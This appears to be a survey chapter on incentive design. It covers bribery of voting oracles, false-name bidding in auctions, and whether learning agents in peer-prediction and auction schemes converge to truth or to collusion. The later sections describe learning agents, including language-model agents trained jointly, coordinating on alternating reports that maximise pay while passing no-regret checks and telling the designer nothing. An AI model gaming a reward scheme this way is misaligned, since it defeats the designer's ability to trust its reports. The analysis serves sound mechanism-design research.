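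Appeals have a similar effect. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a system modelled on Kleros, a blockchain court that has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. A random panel of three jurors decides the case, and each appeal brings in a larger panel, of 7, then 15, then 31. The final ruling determines what the jurors on every panel earn or lose. To defend a false verdict through three appeals, an attacker must bribe a majority of each panel, or 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors. In Schuh's example, the fee is 5 and the penalty for a wrong vote is 200, so ordinary bribes would cost 30 × 205 = 6,150.

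As Schuh acknowledges, a successful P + epsilon attack would still cost nothing. The attacker can also pay the losing side not to appeal, which is cheaper if that side doubts it would win. Buterin found another problem with letting later rounds of voting decide the rewards for earlier ones. If voters expect an attacker to buy a future round, they have a reason to side with the attacker in every earlier round.

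Many systems keep votes secret until voting closes. Each voter submits a scrambled version of their vote, made with a secret number, and later reveals the vote and the number. This prevents voters from copying each other, but a voter can still prove to a briber how they voted by disclosing the secret number. Kleros has studied a rule that would make this risky by letting anyone who learns a juror's vote early take that juror's deposit. The rule would not stop a P + epsilon attack, because the briber can wait until the votes are public.

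Opponents of the attack can also offer bribes. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests that even the basic voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to the attack for this reason. Suppose someone promises 11 to everyone who votes "clear" and loses. A voter who expects "blocked" to win now does better to vote "clear", so voting falsely is no longer the best choice in every case. But someone has to care enough about the truth to put up the money. If a false result harms many people only a little each, they may all wait for someone else to pay.

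The voters could turn the bribe to their advantage. If exactly 51 of them voted "clear" and 50 voted "blocked", the true answer, "clear", would win and the firm would owe 550. Nobody could gain by switching, because a "clear" voter who switched would make "blocked" win and still earn 10, while a "blocked" voter who switched would earn 10 instead of 11. But this requires precise coordination. Buterin considers a looser version in which each voter chooses at random, with the truth slightly more likely, and concludes that each would do better to vote falsely every time.

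### Bidding under two names

False identities can defeat even rules that make honesty a dominant strategy. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, demonstrated this for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG auction, which extends the second-price auction to several goods:

1. Each bidder states what every combination of goods is worth to it.
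2. The auctioneer distributes the goods so that their total stated value is as high as possible.
3. Each winner pays the value that its presence costs the other bidders. This is the highest total value they could have had without the winner, minus the total value they actually get.

A bidder's bid affects what it wins but not the price it pays for it, so a bidder with only one identity does best to bid honestly.

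Suppose firm A values two charging stations, east and west, at 100 as a pair, but either one alone is worth nothing to it. Firm B values each station at 40 and the pair at 80. If both report their values honestly, A wins the pair and pays 80, the value B would have received if A had not taken part.

Now B enters under two names. "B1" bids 100 for the east station and "B2" bids 100 for the west station. Their combined bid of 200 beats A's. Without B1, the most value the others could get is 100, either by giving both stations to A or by giving the west station to B2. With B1 in the auction, B2 still gets 100. B1's presence doesn't reduce what the others get, so B1 pays 100 − 100 = 0. B2 also pays 0, for the same reason. B gets both stations for nothing, the seller loses 80, and the stations go to the firm that values them less.

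The trick works because each name's high bid lowers the other name's price. The auction gives a bidder a reason to be honest if the bidder cares only about the result for one name, but B cares about the combined result for both. Similarly, the two owners who wanted to clear the bridge could lower each other's bills by exaggerating.

Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that two real bidders can do the same. Suppose two separate firms each want one station and value it at 40. If they bid honestly, they lose to A. If each bids 100 for its own station, both win for nothing and each gains 40, without any side payments. The auctioneer receives the same bids as it did from B1 and B2, so it has to charge the same prices.

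Separate firms that collude have to trust each other. If one firm bids 100 and its partner honestly bids 40, they still win, but the first firm pays 100 − 40 = 60 for a station worth 40 to it. The partner pays nothing either way. A single firm using two names doesn't face this risk, and it may need only a new email address to create the extra name. Yokoo and colleagues treat false names as a restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out.

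They also proved that no auction of this kind can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make it a dominant strategy to bid honestly under one name. Their argument works roughly as follows:

- Suppose two firms each want one station and value it at 100, while a third firm values the pair at 120. The first two should win. Either would still win with a value just above 20, so the auction can't charge it much more than 20 without giving it a reason to understate its value.
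- A single firm that values each station at 100 could enter as two firms and pay about 40. To discourage this, the auction must charge it no more than about 40 for the pair.
- A firm that values each station at only 50 can then claim to value each at 100 and buy the pair for about 40. It gains by lying, and the stations don't go to the firm that values them at 120.

An auction that withstands false names must therefore sometimes give goods to the wrong bidder. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) designed such an auction in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*. In their simulations, it produced more total value than always selling all the goods as one bundle.

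Bidders can't gain by using false names in a VCG auction if the goods are substitutes for every bidder. For example, A might value either of two stations at 50 and both at 100, while B values the pair at 80. If B wins both by bidding as B1 and B2, each name pays 50 because it takes a station worth 50 from A. B would then pay 100 for a pair it values at 80.

Real colluders can still gain when the goods are substitutes. Yokoo and colleagues describe two bidders who prefer different goods. Each values its favourite at 10, the other good at 9 and the pair at 18. If they bid honestly, each wins its favourite and pays 8, but if each claims to want only its favourite, both pay nothing.

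### Many names in one vote

If an oracle gave every name one vote, one person could easily capture it by registering many names. If that person controlled all the voters, no payment rule could help, just as none works when every agent colludes and can make side payments. Oracles therefore often give votes in proportion to the tokens a voter holds or puts at risk. Splitting tokens among several names then adds no votes, but a rich participant can still buy influence.

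Accord uses tokens only to choose its jurors. A name's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its deposit, and each name can fill only one place on a panel. Someone with a large deposit can get around this limit by splitting the deposit among many names. The table shows that person's approximate chance of controlling a majority of the panel.

| Share of all deposits | Panel of 3 | Panel of 31 |
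|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 35% | 13% |
| 60 per cent | 65% | 87% |

Larger panels protect against someone who holds less than half of the deposits but help someone who holds more. Accord can also require jurors to prove their identity or qualifications, which makes extra identities harder to get but gives power to whoever issues the proof.

Spreading tokens among many people does not reliably prevent bribery either. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that make decisions by token vote, notes that doing so may even make bribes cheaper. Small holders have little to lose from a successful attack and little influence over the result.

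### Disputed votes on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on real events by buying tokens that pay out if a given answer is correct. An oracle called UMA settles many of these bets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the process. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. The answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. About 1.5 per cent of proposals are challenged. After a challenge, holders of UMA's own token vote in secret. Their vote decides which answer counts as correct, and those who voted for a different answer lose part of their stake.

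In a March 2025 market with about $7 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone proposed "yes" as the result although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but the final result was still "yes". Schuh writes that one actor with about 25 per cent of the voting power changed the outcome.

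Schuh calls this manipulation, but these accounts do not show that voters colluded. A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other voters must have supported the result. They may have had an agreement with the large holder, interpreted the question differently, or feared losing their stake. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early.

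The survey found that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA votes and 13 controlled more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a vote. One person can own several wallets, so control may be more concentrated than that.

Concentrated voting power matters most when the right answer is unclear, because smaller voters have no obvious truth to coordinate on and may follow the large holders. In June 2026, traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a Polymarket contract's requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power.

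The following month, two investors sued Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin. They say the market settled as "no" although Strategy had disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins (Haberler, *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*, 2026). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets is open to manipulation.

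The profit from manipulation can be large. Once "no" is clearly correct, a "yes" token that would pay $1 might sell for 2 cents. A trader could buy a million of them for $20,000 and make $980,000 if the vote wrongly came out "yes". UMA relies partly on the expectation that its token would lose value if voters corrupted the oracle. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to the profit from a particular market and doesn't compensate the victims. A lower token price would also make the next attack cheaper.

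Liu and colleagues propose holding a vote only if the voters have put enough money at risk. If a false result could earn an attacker up to $1 million and half of the votes decide the result, voters must commit at least $2 million. Anyone who buys or casts enough false votes to win then puts at least $1 million at risk. Voters also need to be paid for checking the evidence. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, and under baseline assumptions, the required reward was at most about $120 for 99 per cent of the markets that the system accepted.

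After the vote, anyone can appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can take the deposits of those who voted falsely even if they won. This would make the P + epsilon attack expensive. In the bridge example, at least 51 false voters would each lose their deposit of 200, so the firm would have to pay them more than 10,200 in total to gain 5,000. But the proof that manipulation is unprofitable assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always identifies the false votes. The voters can settle routine disputes on their own, but the system's security depends on an authority that can find out the truth.

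## Whether learning leads to truth or to collusion

A designer who can't check reports against the truth has to compare them with each other, and agents that learn may discover which reports earn the highest rewards. Feng and colleagues studied this problem in the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which rewards two agents for matching on the same task and penalizes them for matching across different tasks. They proved that some learners never become truthful, even though they pass the usual test of good learning. Another family of learners always ends up either reporting truthfully or jointly reversing every report.

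In their version, the agents earn or lose money every day. At the bridge, A earns 1 if its report matches B's report from the same day, and loses 1 if it matches B's report from the day before. B's pay works the same way. If both robots are truthful, each still earns 0.3 a day on average.

### No-regret learners that ignore the bridge

The negative theorem covers rules that base each day's payment on the reports from a fixed number of recent days. Feng and colleagues showed that under every such rule, two agents can both be no-regret learners, each doing at least about as well as the best fixed strategy, without ever settling on truth or on joint reversal.

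The proof constructs such a pair. It divides time into blocks of one day, two days, three days and so on. At the start of each block, each robot invents signals for the whole block, with "clear" as frequent as on the real sensor. It picks one of the four basic strategies (truth, reversal, always "clear" or always "blocked"), applies it to the invented signals and commits to the resulting reports. After the block, the robot calculates what each strategy would have earned and gives more weight to those that would have earned more, much as Randomized Weighted Majority does.

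Neither robot ever uses its sensor, yet neither has a reason to regret this. B's reports are unrelated to the bridge, so A's real signals predict them no better than its invented ones, and any fixed strategy would earn the same on average with real or invented signals. Payments that depend on reports from two different blocks complicate the calculation, but they become rare as the blocks get longer. The first 100 blocks last 5,050 days, and if payments depend partly on the previous day's reports, only about 100 of them span two blocks in that time.

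These robots earn about zero on average under Correlated Agreement, less than truthful robots would. The construction therefore shows that no-regret learners can be useless to the designer, but it doesn't show that they can profit from being useless.

### Alternating reports

A simpler example, which is not in the paper but follows from its payment rule, shows that they can also profit. Suppose both robots report "clear" one day and "blocked" the next, whatever their sensors show. Their reports match every day and never match the other robot's report from the day before, so each robot earns 1 a day, the most the rule can pay.

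The table compares this with what A would have earned from each basic strategy over four days if B alternated and had said "blocked" the day before day one.

| Day | A's signal | B's report | Alternates | Truthful | Reverses | Always "clear" | Always "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | "clear" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | clear | "blocked" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | blocked | "clear" | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
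| 4 | blocked | "blocked" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always saying "clear" gains 1 when B switches to "clear" and loses 1 when B switches back. Truthful reporting and reversal depend on A's signal, which is unrelated to B's alternating reports, so both average zero in the long run. A therefore earns about 1 a day more than any fixed strategy would have, so its regret is about −1 a day. A passes the no-regret test easily while telling the designer nothing.

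If the robots instead took their reports from a shared list of random bits, each would earn 0.5 a day, and no fixed strategy would average more than zero against these reports either.

A designer can make alternation less profitable by using a randomly chosen earlier day for the second comparison. Alternation then earns only 0.5 a day, like the calendar-based reports described above, but still more than truthful reporting.

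### Learners that reach the truth

For their positive theorem, Feng and colleagues restricted how the agents learn. Two agents that learn under Correlated Agreement eventually either both tell the truth or both reverse every report, with probability 1, if they meet these conditions:

- **Signals.** Each signal has two possible values. The pairs of signals are independent from day to day, and the two signals in a pair are positively correlated.
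- **Choices based on totals.** Each agent chooses among the four basic strategies. The probabilities depend only on how much each strategy would have earned in total so far, and the formula for them never changes.
- **Equal treatment.** The formula ignores the strategies' names and never gives a strategy with a higher total a lower probability.
- **Full exploitation.** As one strategy's lead over the others grows without limit, the probability of choosing it approaches 1. The probability of choosing anything else must also fall fast enough.
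- **Private randomness.** Each agent makes a fresh random draw every day, independent of the other agent's draw and of that day's signals.

Hedge with a fixed learning rate, a version of multiplicative weights, meets the conditions on learning. It chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is the strategy's total and *β* is a positive constant. If *β* = 1 and the totals are 6 for truth, −6 for reversal and 0 for both constant reports, it chooses truth 99.5 per cent of the time. Follow the Leader, which always picks the strategy with the highest total and breaks ties at random, also meets the conditions.

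These learners are not a subset of the no-regret learners. The family includes Follow the Leader, which can have high regret in other problems, and excludes the standard no-regret versions of Hedge, whose formula changes because they adjust their learning rate over time. However, Feng and colleagues proved that under a strongly truthful rule, agents that converge to truth have an average regret that approaches zero.

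### Why these learners converge

The proof relies on two facts about the totals, both visible in the table. The total for a constant report always stays in the range from −1 to 1, and the totals for truth and reversal always add up to zero. The proof therefore only needs to follow each robot's total for truth. The argument has four steps.

1. **Constant reports can't take over.** Either truth or reversal always has a total of at least zero, and the robot chooses that strategy with a probability of at least one quarter.
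2. **The robots can't work against each other for ever.** If A is nearly always truthful and B nearly always reverses, each loses about 0.3 a day. The totals that led them to these strategies shrink until at least one robot no longer has a strong preference.
3. **Luck eventually brings them together.** From there, a run of helpful signals and choices can give both robots a high total for the same strategy. For example, both might be truthful for a long time while the bridge itself alternates between clear and blocked, so that each earns 1 a day. The chance of such a run is small but never falls below a fixed positive number, so it happens sooner or later.
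4. **The shared preference strengthens itself.** Once both robots strongly favour truth, it earns each of them about 0.3 a day on average, and their totals for truth tend to grow. Bad luck could still wipe out a lead, but the chance of this falls exponentially with the size of the lead. If it does happen, the process returns to the earlier steps.

The theorem establishes where the learners end up but not how soon they get there. For the bridge, the proof's lower bound on the chance of success in one attempt at the third step is less than 1 in 10^10,000. Learners would probably converge far faster than this bound suggests, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how long they would take.

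The conditions also don't favour truth over reversal. The learners treat all four strategies alike, and payments stay the same if both robots reverse all their reports. Robots that start without a preference are therefore equally likely to end up reporting truthfully or reversing their reports, and the designer has to check the bridge on a few days to find out which.

### A correction and some faulty simulations

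The version of the paper published in 2022 did not require the probability of choosing other strategies to fall fast enough. Sergey Alexeev found a problem with its convergence claim, and Feng and colleagues added the condition in a November 2026 revision.

Suppose a robot has a chance of 1/*t* of straying from the truth on day *t*. This chance approaches zero, but the robot strays about 7 times on average in the first 1,000 days and 14 times in the first million, and it never stops straying. If the chance is 1/*t*² instead, the robot strays fewer than two times on average in total. The new condition rules out learners whose chance of straying is 1/*t*.

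The correction makes little practical difference. Hedge and Follow the Leader both meet the new condition, and even without it, the probability that both agents choose the same informative strategy on a given day approaches 1.

The simulations have more serious problems. Feng and colleagues ran seven learning rules for 800 rounds each and repeated this 400 times. The probabilities they listed for the four pairs of signals added up to 1.2, and the way the program used them reduced the last one from 0.4 to 0.2. When one agent saw the second signal, the other had therefore seen it only half the time, and the signals did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The published measure of convergence also counted pairs that had settled on the same constant report.

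The revision explains both problems but keeps the original figures and adds no new simulations. The figures therefore don't verify the theorem, and the proof is its only support.

### Learning in a large population

Other evidence comes from a model in which many agents learn at once. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, compared several payment rules this way. Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If a share *x* of the population uses a strategy that earns *U*, and the average agent earns *A*, that share grows at the rate

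*x*(*U* − *A*).

This is what multiplicative weights becomes when each adjustment is very small. The researchers measured how many starting mixtures of strategies led to a fully truthful population.

In the bridge example, the payment rule determines when truthful reporting spreads. Suppose a share *p* of robots is truthful and the rest always say "clear". Under simple matching, truthful reporting spreads only if *p* starts above 0.625, the same threshold as for two robots. Under Correlated Agreement, truthful robots earn 0.3*p* and the others earn nothing, so truthful reporting spreads from any starting share above zero.

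Shnayder and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Simple matching and the original form of peer prediction often led to constant reports, even in some cases where at least half the population started out truthful. Jurca and Faltings's rule for four reports prevents unanimous reports from being an equilibrium, but populations still moved to mixtures that were very close to unanimous. With two signals, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, on which Correlated Agreement is based, led to truthful reporting from every starting mixture.

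To test more realistic cases, they estimated signal probabilities for 104 questions from the student assessments that the Correlated Agreement paper also used. They tried 100 random starting mixtures for each question. Correlated Agreement was among the rules that most reliably led to truth. One other rule did about as well, but only when very many people assessed each piece of work. With three assessors, a typical number for online courses, it did worse.

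These results depend on which strategies the agents can choose. Shnayder and colleagues left out reversal and other relabellings, and they broke ties between truth and other informative strategies in favour of truth. They also assumed that the students in the original data had reported honestly. Most importantly for collusion, no agent could alternate or use the date.

If alternation is added to the example, truth no longer spreads from every starting mixture, though it is still stable against a few alternating robots. Suppose a share *q* of robots alternates according to the date and the rest are truthful. If the designer compares each report with one from the day before, an alternating robot earns *q* on average and a truthful one earns 0.3(1 − *q*), so alternation spreads once *q* is above 23 per cent. Comparing with a random earlier day raises this threshold to 37.5 per cent.

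### When sensors show more than "clear" or "blocked"

Even learners that use their signals may not use them as the designer intended. A sensor might measure the depth of water on the bridge, and each robot must then decide how much water counts as "blocked". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied how such cut-offs shift when the agents whose signals are closest to them change their reports first.

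In their main example, each agent's reading is the sum of a shared quantity and a private error, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the designer asks the robots to say "blocked" for any reading above 0.1. Given a reading of 0.11, a robot has only a 48 per cent chance that the other robot's reading is above 0.1, so under simple matching it does better to say "clear". As robots near the cut-off do this, the cut-off in use rises, and robots just above the new one have the same incentive, until every robot always says "clear".

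Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse but still moves the cut-off. Suppose the designer wants a cut-off of 1, and 76 per cent of readings fall below it. A robot with a reading just under 1 expects the other robot to say "clear" 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent on an unrelated day, so the robot does better to say "blocked". The cut-off then falls until it reaches 0, the only stable value in this example.

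Frongillo and colleagues found that this rule often has just one stable cut-off, which the designer can't choose. The determinant rule that Chen and colleagues used for language-model judges has similar limits. As a partial remedy, Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for "low", "medium" or "high" under Correlated Agreement and then converting the answers into two categories. In their normal-distribution example, this gives the designer more stable cut-offs to choose from.

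### More agents and language models

Feng and colleagues' theorem covers two agents with two signals, and they leave open whether any rule guarantees convergence to truth with more signals. Chen and colleagues' convergence proof allows more agents but also only two possible verdicts, and it applies only near truthful reporting. They describe the equilibrium as unique, which can be true only within that region, because the agents would score just as well if they all reversed their reports. In their experiments, the judges made ten rounds of updates on eight questions at a time, which is too few to show whether they would eventually learn to coordinate.

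Qiu and colleagues also proved that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when language models have different prior beliefs, if there are enough participants and enough expert models to score them, and if the experts' beliefs are drawn from a common distribution. Halving the most that a participant could gain by lying takes slightly more than twice as many participants and experts. If the models are already honest, none can gain much by lying, but the result does not show that training would make them honest.

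### Which kind of learner is realistic

Unlike the learners in Feng and colleagues' theorem, many practical learners see only the reward for what they did. Suppose both robots run a program that picks the strategy with the highest average reward so far and breaks ties by choosing the one it used longest ago. If always "clear" and always "blocked" have both earned 1 whenever the robots used them, the robots switch between the two every day and keep earning 1. The theorem's learners would not come to favour either constant report, because they would calculate that using it every day would have earned nothing overall.

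Research on pricing shows how this kind of coordination can arise without communication. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studies two sellers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each seller's program sees only its own prices and profits and doesn't know it has a competitor.

Suppose each seller earns 0.6 if both charge a high price and 0.3 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. A low price therefore earns more whatever the competitor charges. If the competitor charges a high price half the time, regardless of what the seller does, a low price earns 0.65 on average and a high price earns 0.3. But if the two sellers' pricing programs always make the same choice, a high price earns each seller 0.6 and a low price earns 0.3, so both programs learn to charge the high price.

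| Learning programs | Do they end up colluding? |
|---|---|
| Both keep making some random choices for ever | Never, in the long run |
| Both explore at random but gradually stop | Sometimes |
| Both are identical and make no random choices | Always |

Private randomness is therefore an important condition for preventing collusion, and two robots with the same program and random seed don't meet it. A small amount of randomness may not be enough, since Douglas and colleagues found that collusion could persist even when the programs broke ties at random. The programs that never collude also serve their owners less well, because they keep making choices that are worse by their own estimates.

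Independent exploration does not always prevent coordination either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied Q-learners that explore separately in the same type of game. When both learners happened to change their behaviour at nearly the same time, their errors in estimating the rewards reinforced each other, and they colluded for long periods. Douglas and colleagues found no lasting collusion with the same kind of constant exploration. This may be because their programs weight all past rewards equally, while a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent ones.

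These two studies show that learners can come to prefer a strategy because their choices are correlated, even though each could earn more by changing alone. Alternating reports should be easier to sustain, since a robot that leaves the pattern immediately earns less. However, neither study tested peer prediction, and a price war is a different problem from a false report.

Memory makes alternation easier to learn. A robot that remembers its last report can learn to say the opposite, and one that knows the date can learn to alternate by date. Many language-model agents receive both kinds of information as text. Two robots would still need to alternate in step, because if one said "clear" whenever the other said "blocked", each would lose 1 a day.

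Joint training can remove this obstacle. Training that maximizes the two robots' combined pay favors synchronized alternation, because alternation earns them a total of 2 a day and telling the truth earns 0.6. Agents that share one set of network weights, as Ohsawa's do, also tend to respond to the same date in the same way.

Feng and colleagues' positive theorem is therefore a poor guide to how agents behave when they have memory or train together, though such agents will not necessarily collude. A designer can bring them closer to the theorem's conditions by training them separately, giving them different random seeds, and hiding dates and past reports from them, but robots at a real bridge will still know the date.

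## Truthful auctions with learning bidders

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and each bidder does best to bid its true value whatever the others do. Most peer-prediction rules, by contrast, make honesty an agent's best choice only if the other agents are honest.

But other bids often earn as much as the truthful one. Suppose a charging station is worth 0.5 to firm B. If firm A bids 0.3, B wins with any higher bid and pays 0.3. If A bids 0.8, B loses and earns nothing whether it bids 0.5 or 0.1. A program that learns from reward can't learn to prefer one of two bids if they always earn the same.

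### Why the losing agent stops learning

Many advertisers leave their bidding to software. The advertiser (the user) tells a program (the agent) what a click is worth, and the agent bids in a long series of auctions. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies what happens when these agents are no-regret learners, an assumption that seems reasonable based on real advertising data.

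Suppose the station is always worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. Both agents use multiplicative weights and never bid more than the value their user gave them. If both bid truthfully, A wins and pays 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that A's agent instead ends up bidding at random between 0.5 and 1, while B's agent keeps using every bid from 0 to 0.5. A always wins, but pays less than 0.5 on average. In a simulation the average price was about 0.27, close to the 0.25 that completely random bids by B's agent would have produced, so B's agent had learned very little.

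The table shows what B's agent can learn from one auction.

| A's bid | B's reward for bidding 0.1 | B's reward for bidding 0.3 | B's reward for bidding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's agent learns to bid higher only when A's agent bids low. Early on, B's agent bids 0.5 fairly often, so A's agent learns that its low bids sometimes lose while bids above 0.5 always win. A's agent soon stops bidding low, so the total number of its low bids is limited however long the auctions continue. After that, all of B's permitted bids earn nothing, so their weights stop changing.

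Neither agent has any lasting regret. B's agent earns nothing, but no fixed bid would have earned more. A pays a lower price because B's agent has failed to learn the truthful bid. This isn't collusion, because B gains nothing from the lower price.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

This failure gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose the station is worth only 0.4 to A and still 0.5 to B. If A's user is honest, A's agent always loses. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent nearly always wins and pays about 0.27, which leaves A a profit of about 0.13. The station then goes to the firm that values it less. In a single auction against an honest rival, the same lie would have cost A 0.1, but here it is profitable because it changes what B's agent learns.

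A bigger lie works even better because A's agent then starts with random bids over a wider range, so fewer of them are low enough for B's agent to learn from.

In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan showed that users can gain by misreporting in many other games, including some where honest play is a dominant strategy. In one example, two firms choose how much of a product to make. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 0.5 to make.

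| Costs the users report | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 (the truth) | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| One reports 0.375, the other 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| Both report 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

An agent that believes its costs are low produces more, and its rival's agent responds by producing less. A user therefore gains by understating costs if the other user is honest. But when both users choose their best lie, both report 0.4, and both firms earn less than if both users had been honest. Customers also pay a lower price, whereas collusion would raise it.

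### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders have a reason to bid less than their value. However, when learning agents bid for users, a first-price auction can give the users a better reason to be honest than a second-price auction does.

Suppose again that the station is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. If A's agent wins with a bid of 0.8, it earns 0.2, but it would have earned 0.4 by winning with 0.6. A's agent therefore lowers its bids until it sometimes loses, and B's agent learns from those wins to bid more. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, B's agent settled on bids of about 0.5 and A's agent bid just above that. The result is the same as in a second-price auction with truthful bids, so a user has almost nothing to gain by misreporting.

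Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for mean-based learners, provided the long-run pattern of bids settles down. A mean-based learner rarely uses an action that would have earned clearly less in total than another. Having no regret isn't enough by itself. Suppose the station is worth 1 to both firms, and their agents repeat a cycle of four auctions, both bidding 0, then 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Ties are broken at random, so each agent averages 0.271. No fixed bid would have earned more than about 0.27, so neither agent has any regret, yet the seller's average revenue is 0.46 instead of about 1.

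These agents pass the no-regret test while colluding, like the robots that alternated their reports. Mean-based learners would abandon the pattern by no longer bidding 0, because always bidding 0.01 against it earns almost 0.25 on average, while always bidding 0 earns 0.125.

First-price rules can also fail when there are several items. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated an auction for two advertising slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other, between two users who valued a click equally. When the users reported their values honestly to their agents, the seller received 31 per cent of the total value. When they chose their reports strategically, one user exaggerated as much as possible and the other understated its value. The seller's share then fell to 11 per cent.

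Q-learning agents can reverse the comparison between the two auction formats. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that in Banchio and Skrzypacz's *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), such bidders colluded tacitly in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. Telling them the winning bid after each auction made the first-price format more competitive.

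One likely reason is that many more bids can break up collusion in a second-price auction than in a first-price auction. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and both bid 0.1, so that each earns 0.45 on average. In a second-price auction, any higher bid wins the item for 0.1 and earns 0.9. In a first-price auction, a bid of 0.2 earns 0.8, but a bid of 0.6 earns only 0.4. An agent that explores at random is therefore less likely to find a profitable alternative in a first-price auction.

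The auction format that earns the seller more also varies among other kinds of bidding software. In experiments from *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), second-price auctions earned more when bidders used two learning methods that take the current situation into account, while first-price auctions earned more when bidders used programs that spread a fixed budget over time.

### When values change

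In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) proved that mean-based bidders in second-price auctions learn, with high probability, to bid truthfully. The proof assumes that each bidder draws a new value for every auction.

Because values change, no firm always loses. B may value the station at 0.5 today while A values it at 0.4. If B's agent bids 0.3, it misses a profit of 0.1. Such cases recur even after A's agent has become truthful, so B's agent keeps getting evidence that it should bid its value.

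The proof also requires all agents to begin with a long period of random bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that a long enough period would lead to truthful bidding even with fixed values, because the eventual loser would see many low bids from the eventual winner before the winner stopped making them. The two papers therefore differ in the initial random bidding as well as in whether values change, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to changing values alone.

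With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the theorem requires about 7.7 million rounds of random bidding to guarantee that each agent is eventually truthful at least 99 per cent of the time. Agents learned much faster in the simulations. Those that used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the rewards, also became truthful, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Making truth strictly better

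Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) returned to fixed values in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* and looked for ways to keep the losing agent learning. They first showed that the outcome depends on the two agents' relative learning rates.

The winner's agent makes more low bids before it stops if it learns slowly, and the loser's agent changes its behaviour more after each of those bids if it learns quickly. Suppose that, over the whole learning period, truthful bidding would have earned B's agent 100 more than some lower bid. With a learning rate of 0.001, the truthful bid's final weight is only *e*^0.1, or about 1.1, times the lower bid's. With a rate of 0.1, it is *e*^10, or about 22,000, times the lower bid's.

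Aggarwal and colleagues proved that the loser's agent becomes truthful if the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's grows without limit as the number of auctions increases. If the loser's agent learns no faster than the winner's, it continues to bid too low. The second result holds for any truthful auction without random elements in which the winner makes a profit. A seller can't count on favourable learning rates, because the bidders choose their own software.

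The seller can instead add some randomness. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an auction in which the seller picks one of two bidders at random and gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid. An equivalent method is to offer the chosen bidder a random price between 0 and 1, and sell the item if the bid is at least as high. A bidder with value *v* that bids *b* earns, on average,

*vb*/2 − *b*²/4.

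A bidder earns the most when *b* = *v*, and any other bid earns (*v* − *b*)²/4 less. If B values the station at 0.5, it earns 0.0625 by bidding 0.5 and 0.0525 by bidding 0.3. These amounts don't depend on A's bid, so B's agent can't get stuck. Aggarwal and colleagues call such a rule strictly incentive-compatible, because bidding truthfully earns more than any other bid, whatever the other bidders do.

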